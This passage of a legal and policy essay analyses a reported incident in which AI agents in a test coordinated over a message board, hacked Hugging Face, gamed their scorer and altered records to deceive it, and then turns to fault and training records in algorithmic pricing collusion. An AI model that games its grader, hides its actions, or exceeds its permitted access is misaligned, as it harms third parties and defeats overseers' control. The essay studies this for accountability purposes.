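At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two reasons, so we can't tell from the counts alone which mattered more. When the model picked a primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. METR warns that these two were often hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer. METR also had no time to check the classifications carefully. The scorer therefore seems to be the group's main motive, but the evidence is much weaker for any particular agent.

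METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that powered the other 5 percent of the agents. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, although all the cases METR found were small tests. As with the language models that set prices, an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

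The investigation was not fully independent. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it provided about $400,000 worth of free model use. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting decisions.

### Different motives and a common project

Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. One that became an important coordinator wrote only that it might find useful records and could "help broader ecosystem". A few held back. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another took part but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. The agent that had found working Hugging Face passwords later vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access, because it considered this social engineering, or tricking a person into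 helping. Nearly all of these agents were copies of the same model in similar situations, yet they did not all act for the same reasons.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If a human hacker had written this, it would be strong evidence of knowledge. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

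Concealment is also often evidence of a guilty mind, and at least 20 percent of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own actions. In the cases METR examined, they wanted to deceive the automated scorer. They rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, although some gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files they sent to Hugging Face. Most of the concealment is therefore consistent with trying to pass the test, and provides little evidence about whether the agents were trying to hide wrongdoing from OpenAI.

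The agents come much closer to having a shared plan, in Bratman's sense, than any of the pricing programs that could not exchange messages. They divided up the work, gave each other assignments, and sometimes announced a step in advance so others could veto it. Some even risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. But these sacrifices were often smaller than they looked. Many volunteers thought they had already failed because they had seen a flag they were not supposed to have. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

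Even a real plan among the agents in the test would not meet the antitrust requirement of an agreement, because they all worked for OpenAI. The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld* (1984) that a parent company cannot conspire with its wholly owned subsidiary under Section 1, and reasoned that a firm's own employees acting for it do not count as separate parties either.

### What training may have contributed

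OpenAI traces the behaviour to training runs in May. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach. The agent kept looking for ways around the restriction. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a different file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and these grew into the first message board. While this board existed, OpenAI trained the internal model behind most of the July attack.

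Training can reward an agent for succeeding even when the developer would not have approved of its method. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. OpenAI found evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. According to an article carried by NASCUS, Eric Wallace, a member of OpenAI's alignment research team, said researchers had found a related behaviour in training for almost every worrying one in the test. He said only that the training behaviours "might have contributed".

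According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 percent. This suggests that agents mostly turned to each other when they were stuck.

Earlier experiments make the scorer motive more plausible. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just …*, a post on LessWrong, cites research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on models that had extensive reinforcement learning but no safety training. The research found that these models became more likely to side with whatever graded them, even against the wishes of the user or developer. The post calls this a precedent for the Hugging Face case but doesn't claim that it proves the cause.

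As in the pricing experiments, the developer rewarded a result and the agents found their own way to it. But Calvano and colleagues could remove their agents' memory, train them again and see prices fall. Similar behaviour in training and in the test does not establish that one caused the other. Training a comparable model without the impossible tasks or the message board would better test whether it did.

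METR had argued in July that investigators should examine how agents' motives arise from training, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes. But the terms of its own investigation excluded that question, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the internal model. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many followed requests from strangers. METR did not investigate this either, so it is unclear how much of the attack came from a general habit of cooperating and how much from the pressure of impossible tasks.

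### California's case against the developer

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes two legal claims. One is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. The state wants a court order to stop the practices, compensation for money people lost, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

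The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, removed protections for testing, used a flawed test environment, and ignored or missed warnings. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still has to prove these allegations.

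None of this requires the agents to have intended anything. If a dog has bitten people before, its owner can be liable when it bites again, whatever the dog intended. Liability depends on whether the owner knew of the danger and took enough care. This is close to the standard of reasonableness that Ayres and Balkin propose for people who use AI.

The company's own state of mind may still matter. If California argues that a business practice was unlawful because it broke another statute, it must prove whatever state of mind that statute requires. But a practice can count as fraudulent under California's law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone.

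OpenAI's own timeline supports part of the state's argument. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had compromised an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

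OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the importance of the messages, and that the agents later used a previously unknown security flaw. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. If the leaders did not understand the risk, that suggests negligence more than recklessness, but a court might attribute the staff's knowledge to the company.

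The state does not have to prove why the agents acted, but METR's findings about their motives may help show what OpenAI should have expected. Developers have long known that models may cheat to obtain a reward, and OpenAI's report calls this a common problem. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass an impossible test, they did on a larger scale what models had already done in training. That would have been easier to anticipate than an attack with a motive that had never appeared before.

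In a statement to CNBC quoted by Smalley, OpenAI said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It pointed to the two published reports, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. These steps came after the attack, so they are more relevant to what a court should order now than to whether OpenAI was careful enough in July. OpenAI said the suit singles it out for "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". That claim could help OpenAI if its precautions matched those of its competitors, but it also makes the risk easier to call foreseeable.

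The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety".

### Why the same approach is harder in pricing cases

The Hugging Face agents left much more explicit evidence of coordination than the hotel guests have, but California mostly does not need it. A break-in harms its victim whether or not the intruders agreed on anything, so the state can go straight to whether the developer took enough care. High prices also harm customers, but a plaintiff suing under Section 1 would have to prove an agreement even after showing that the firm should have foreseen those prices.

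Intent would also be hard to prove in a criminal case over the hack. The main federal computer crime statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. California's civil claims avoid this difficulty. The state could try a similar claim against a supplier that sold pricing software after its own tests showed that the software raised prices. But the state would have to persuade a court that the sale was an unfair practice even though the supplier's customers may lawfully match each other's prices.

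## What training records can prove about fault

METR could not rerun the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had already deactivated it. Anyone investigating a pricing program would have the same problem unless the firm had kept a training record. That record includes the code, reward, data, logs, saved versions of the program, and random seeds (the numbers that determine its random choices). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso published their code, settings, seeds and final Q-tables, so others can repeat their tests. A firm's files would also contain emails, test reports and launch approvals, which plaintiffs would normally obtain through discovery.

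| Step | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Read the reward, settings and data sources | What did the firm ask the program to do, and with whose data? |
| Test the saved versions in order of date | When did prices rise, and what had just changed? |
| Retrain the program with one thing changed | What caused the high price? |
| Pair the frozen program with unfamiliar ones | Does it keep prices high with any rival, or only with its usual one? |
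| Compare what engineers were shown with what they did next | Who knew of the risk, and how did they respond? |

### Reading the reward, settings and data

In most of the experiments, the reward is the seller's own profit. Suppose two sellers in the $4 example each add w times the other's profit to their reward. Even if they consider only today's reward, they will settle at a price of 12/(3 − w) dollars. When w is 0, this is the competitive price of $4. When w is 1, they reach the monopoly price of $6 without needing threats. When w is −1, each seller is rewarded for earning more than its rival, and the price falls to $3.

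A less obvious setting can have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay*, Han (2025) studied agents that store past periods and learn from a sample of them, and changed which periods they were likely to sample. If a setting called λ was positive, agents learned more often from choices that had tended to earn them less than their rival. Pairs of agents reached an average profit gain of 0.83 with λ at 0.02, but most earned less than the competitive profit with λ at −0.002. The reward was the agent's own profit in both cases, so an expert who read only the reward would miss the cause of the difference.

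The expert would also trace where each input came from, since using a rival's confidential bookings raises different legal questions from using posted prices. But removing rivals' prices from the inputs may not lower the prices the program sets. In *By Fair Means or Foul*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues trained groups of three and five sellers with deep reinforcement learning. The sellers reached similarly high prices whether or not they could see their rivals' prices. The paper considers whether the reward itself could pass on information about competitors, because a seller's profit depends on their prices. That might supply the contact that EU law requires for a concerted practice. The paper answers that any firm is allowed to learn from its own profit. This seems right, because otherwise a firm could be treated as having contact with its rivals just for tracking its own revenue.

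### Dating the rise in prices

Firms often save versions of a program as it trains. An expert can freeze each one, run it against the rival's version from the same date and see when prices rose. If prices jumped between the March and April versions, the expert would look for new data, a changed setting or a new rival in those weeks.

Schlechtinger and colleagues point out that investigators can usually trace human collusion to particular acts, whereas collusion between programs develops over a phase. In their simulation, the phase begins when the average price almost stops moving, provided it stays that way until the end of the run and for more than 100 rounds. This definition dates when prices settled, but two sellers that settled at a competitive $4 would also meet it. Nobody could have applied it at the time, because it depends on what happens later. The date could help a court calculate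 damages, but it is weak evidence of what the firm could have noticed that day.

### Retraining with one thing changed

Each change to the training tests a different explanation. If the price falls when the expert sets the weight on later profit to zero, the program was probably giving up profit today to earn more later. If the price falls when the expert removes the program's memory of past prices, its responses to the rival probably helped keep the price high. The expert can also replace the rival with one that always charges $6. The most profitable price is then $4.50, so a program that still learns to charge $6 probably has a poor estimate of what lower prices would earn.

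The comparison is only reliable if nothing else changes. Han's comparison of two values of λ meets this condition, but the one with ordinary Q-learning doesn't, because the ordinary agents learned from one period at a time, while the others sampled eight periods from a store of 1,000. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* is a better model. It trained agents with 100 different seeds in each of two markets that differed only in a rule reserving some customers for sellers that undercut. Prices were 11.75 percent above the competitive level without the rule and 6.23 percent above it with the rule.

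Repeating the training with many seeds also helps to show what a firm could have foreseen. Suppose an expert trains the program 100 times and it reaches about $6 in only three runs. A firm that ran five such tests before launch had an 86 percent chance of never seeing that price. If the program reaches $6 in 60 of the 100 runs, that chance is about 1 percent, and a firm that reports five clean tests would need to explain how it got them.

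A firm could train 20 versions of its pricing program with the same reward but different random seeds, then launch the one that earned the most against the rival's program. If its engineers knew that this version earned more because both programs kept prices high, their choice would be evidence of purpose, even though the reward was neutral.

Coordination usually collapses in a rematching test, so a program that keeps prices high against programs it didn't train with needs an explanation. Han's agents with a positive λ kept prices high in this way, and the expert would ask why the firm had chosen a positive λ.

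The last step in the table bears most directly on state of mind. Access records, charts from a launch meeting and replies to an engineer's message would be better evidence than a log of high prices on a server, because the log alone does not prove that anyone read it. These records would be especially useful if they showed whether people then delayed the launch, changed the program and tested it again, or went ahead anyway.

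### Tracing a language model's behaviour to its training examples

When a firm uses a language model to set prices, the record starts with the prompt, which the firm or its supplier wrote. The firm may also have fine-tuned the model, training it further on the firm's own examples. If these included decisions by managers who refused to undercut a rival, the model may have learned to do the same. An expert could repeat the fine-tuning without those examples and compare the two models' prices.

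*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats this kind of retraining as the true measure of influence, but it is expensive. Researchers therefore try to estimate the result without retraining. The best-known estimate, the influence function, gives a training example z this score for its effect on an output y:

influence = g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the change to the model's internal numbers that would most quickly make the text z more likely, and g(y) is the same for the output. H⁻¹ corrects for the model being more sensitive to some changes than to others. The score is high if learning z would also make y more likely. Calculating H exactly is impractical for a large model, so each method approximates it differently.

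These methods are not yet accurate enough to settle a case. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues in which documents supporting a model's factual answer were among the 500 highest-ranked only 30 to 55 percent of the time. For a stricter check, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without all the sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern, to confirm where the models had learned it. The examples that the methods ranked as influential were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern.

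In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible for its answers. When each fact appeared in one document, a method called TRAK found about 90 percent of these documents and another, EK-FAC, found 70 percent. When each fact appeared in 50 documents, TRAK found less than 10 percent and EK-FAC found 45 percent. A firm's emails about avoiding price wars would resemble the 50-document case, since many would make the same point in different words.

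The standard methods average over a whole document, which obscures the few words that matter. Yu and colleagues changed how the methods weight words and scored only the most relevant ones, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. Keyword search also did well, partly because the invented facts had distinctive names. An investigator should probably start by searching the fine-tuning data for "price war".

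A pricing plan is harder to trace to training data than a fact, because it can combine many examples and nobody knows the correct answer in advance. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimates of training examples' influence corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting those examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim. A court could require experts to name their method before they see its results, then confirm those results by repeating the fine-tuning without the flagged examples.

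### Four histories behind the same price

Suppose a seller's program and a rival's program have both charged $6 for a year in a market where the competitive price is $4. The seller's finished program could be identical in all four of the following cases, so testing it would not distinguish them.

| Training history | Likely level of fault | What could rebut this |
|---|---|---|
| The reward includes the rival's profit | Purpose | One company owns both sellers, or an engineer copied the term by mistake |
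| The reward is neutral, but logs showed coordination before launch | Knowledge or recklessness | Nobody read the logs, or the firm fixed the program and tested it again |
| The reward is neutral and nobody tested the program | Negligence | A reasonable test would have found nothing |
| The program passed its tests, but the firm ignored a warning after launch | None at launch, recklessness after the warning | The warning was vague, or the firm investigated and found an innocent cause |

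Including the rival's profit in a seller's reward is strong evidence of purpose, and it could also support a claim that the firms agreed. If only one seller adds the rival's full profit, it charges about $5.14 and its rival about $4.29. It earns $30.86 a day, less than the $32 it would earn under competition, while its rival earns $36.73. If both add the term, each earns $36. A firm would have little reason to include it unless it expected its rival to keep prices high too, so a court could treat including it as conduct against self-interest. The firm might reply that an engineer had reused code from a project on cooperating robots. If that is true and nobody noticed, the fault is closer to negligence.

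If training logs showed coordination before launch, the level of fault depends on how certain the people who read them were that it would also happen in the market. Firms are likely to train a program against a copy of itself, so the logs might not show how it would behave against its real rival. A manager who launched the program after seeing only those results took a serious risk but was not practically certain that prices would be high. The manager would be much closer to knowledge if further tests had shown prices recovering against the rival's actual program.

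A firm that never tested its program was negligent only if a reasonable firm in its position would have done so. That is easier to argue when the firm is a software supplier than when it is a small shop. If the launch version still exists, an expert can run the missing test. If the program passes, the firm's failure to test made no difference. But an email in which a manager cancels the test for fear of the result could raise the firm's fault from negligence to knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that people can count as knowing a fact if they believe it is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it.

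The firm that ignored a warning had done nothing wrong at launch if its tests were reasonable. But the rematching tests by Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest that many programs that later learn to coordinate would pass a short test against an unfamiliar program. A firm that knew this should have left learning on during the test. After launch, the date of the warning matters most. An engineer's message that both programs had stopped undercutting each other would put the firm on notice, whereas one automatic alert among hundreds might not. The firm would be at fault only for the period after it had had reasonable time to respond.

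None of these histories proves an agreement, so even the most incriminating one would not be enough for a US price-fixing conviction. They matter more under laws that already cover the firm's conduct and make liability depend on its state of mind, such as New York's law on rental software.

### Whether a cheap test was available

A firm is easier to call negligent if it could have found the problem with little effort. In *Winning at Any Cost* (2021), Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues had three learning agents play rock paper scissors and found that the agents' choices passed through recognisable stages. The researchers suggested that software could use such stages to warn of collusion.

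Schlechtinger (2024), in *Investigating, Predicting, and Mitigating Collusive Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Pricing AIs*, used a simple statistical model to predict whether each of three simulated sellers would next raise, lower or keep its price, based on its current price and the point in the simulation. The model was right 98.6 percent of the time, but always guessing "higher" would have been right 92.3 percent of the time, because prices usually rose in small steps and then dropped sharply. The model's accuracy rose from about 82 to 100 percent during training, as prices settled into this pattern.

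Such a test would be easy to run, but predictable prices are a poor sign of collusion, because two sellers that charge a competitive $4 every day are also predictable. Schlechtinger likewise calls the result an indicator, not proof. A firm would learn more by running its program against a copy of itself and comparing the resulting price with an estimate of the competitive price. The 2020 experiment had already shown how to do this.

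Schlechtinger then tried to prevent high prices by discouraging predictable behaviour during training. Neither changing the sellers' prices directly nor reducing their reward a little in every period worked, but a rare, very large penalty broke up the pricing pattern. Even then, prices fell to about the competitive level only when every customer bought from the cheapest seller. The method also assumes that all competitors adopt it.

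In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) had more success in the same market as the 2020 experiment. They penalised each agent for pricing differently after a rival's low price than after a high one, and added invented experiences in which nobody punished a price cut. Together, these changes reduced the profit gain from 0.88 to less than 0.01, while the penalty alone reduced it only partly. The method targets only collusion that depends on threats, and its guarantee covers only two sellers. The penalty could also discourage ordinary competitive price cuts.

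A court would have to judge the firm by the methods available when it launched. A seller that started in 2024 could have run two copies of its program against each other, but it could not have used a method published in September 2026.

### What the record leaves out

The rival's half of the record is usually missing. Without the rival's program, an expert cannot reproduce how the two programs set prices together, and the cause may lie entirely in the missing program. Grondin and colleagues describe "adversarial collusion", in which one seller exploits regularities in its competitors' programs so that every seller earns more. The competitors' records would then show neutral training and high prices with no apparent cause. A court may therefore need records from both firms before it can blame or clear either one.

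If a program keeps learning after launch, the version an investigator receives may differ from the one that raised prices a year earlier. The firm would have to save versions regularly to preserve the earlier one.

Retraining may also give a different result each time. A Q-learning program with the same code and seed should repeat itself exactly in a simulation. Neural networks sometimes do not, because graphics chips can add numbers in a different order and tiny rounding differences grow during training. The expert also cannot rerun the real market, and so has to simulate customers and perhaps the rival. Retraining can therefore estimate how often this kind of training leads to high prices, but it does not establish what happened in the case before the court.

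Firms can lose records or keep only the favourable ones. Under US federal rules, a firm that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records, so routine deletion before then will often go unpunished. If the firm fails to take those steps and nobody can replace the lost records, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. But it can tell jurors to presume the lost records were unfavourable only if the firm meant to deprive its opponent of them. Selective records are harder to spot, but an investigator can look for gaps in version numbers or compare the saved versions with the firm's computing bills.

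Even a complete training record may show what caused prices to rise without showing the motive. Han presents the sampling method partly as a remedy for overfitting to one partner. A firm could adopt it for that reason and raise its prices by accident. Retraining would show that the method caused the increase, but only the engineers' messages or testimony could show why they chose it.

### Whether an innocent history should excuse the firm

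The case for excusing the firm is that US law lets human managers match a rival's high price as long as they have not agreed to do so. A firm that used a neutral reward, tested its program properly and received no warning has been more careful than the law requires of those managers. A penalty would punish the firm for bad luck, and might discourage others from using software that often sets lower prices.

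But customers pay $6 however the program learned to charge it. If firms could always keep the profits when a program's training history was innocent, they would benefit from using programs whose behaviour they could not predict. Diamantis's argument that a company should answer for software it controls and benefits from applies here too. The proposed audit for regret does not depend on a program's history either.

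As a reasonable compromise, a legislature could let regulators order a firm to change its program without proving fault, and reserve fines for firms that knew of the problem or should have known. Once a firm has been told of the problem, it can no longer explain why it still charges $6 by pointing to its innocent history.

Past profits are a harder question. At $6, each seller earns $4 a day more than it would at the competitive price, but the customers who buy its six units pay $12 more in total. Giving them the extra profit would therefore cover only a third of what they overpaid, and compensating them in full would cost an innocent firm three times what it gained. Either way, the court would have to estimate the competitive price.

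### Whether a duty to keep records would deter testing

Firms have a reason to avoid tests if the results can be used against them. In the four histories, the firm that found coordination before launch is in a worse position than the one that never tested for it. A duty to keep test results, without a duty to test, would give firms even more reason not to test. Firms might also run tests through their lawyers to keep the results confidential, or discuss the results only by phone.

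But records also protect careful firms, which could not otherwise prove that their tests were sound. Storage need not cost much. A Q-table from the 2020 experiment takes up about 27 kilobytes, so a copy for every day of the year would need about 10 megabytes. Neural networks take more space. A shop that rents a language model usually has no copy of the model to save, but it can still keep its prompts and the model's notes, while the supplier keeps the old versions of the model.

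How long firms must keep the records also matters. The EU's AI Act requires firms to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary retail pricing. At German petrol stations, the main increase in margins came only after a year, so under a six-month rule, firms could delete the logs from the launch of the pricing software before anyone noticed the increase.

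The deterrent would be weaker if the law required a basic test before launch and treated a missing result as a failed one, because a firm could no longer gain by skipping the test. Legislators could also protect firms that act on bad results. Under US evidence law, a plaintiff cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because this would discourage repairs. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using a firm's decision to retrain its program as proof of fault. The rule should not cover the test result itself, which would be the best evidence against a firm that saw the problem and launched anyway.
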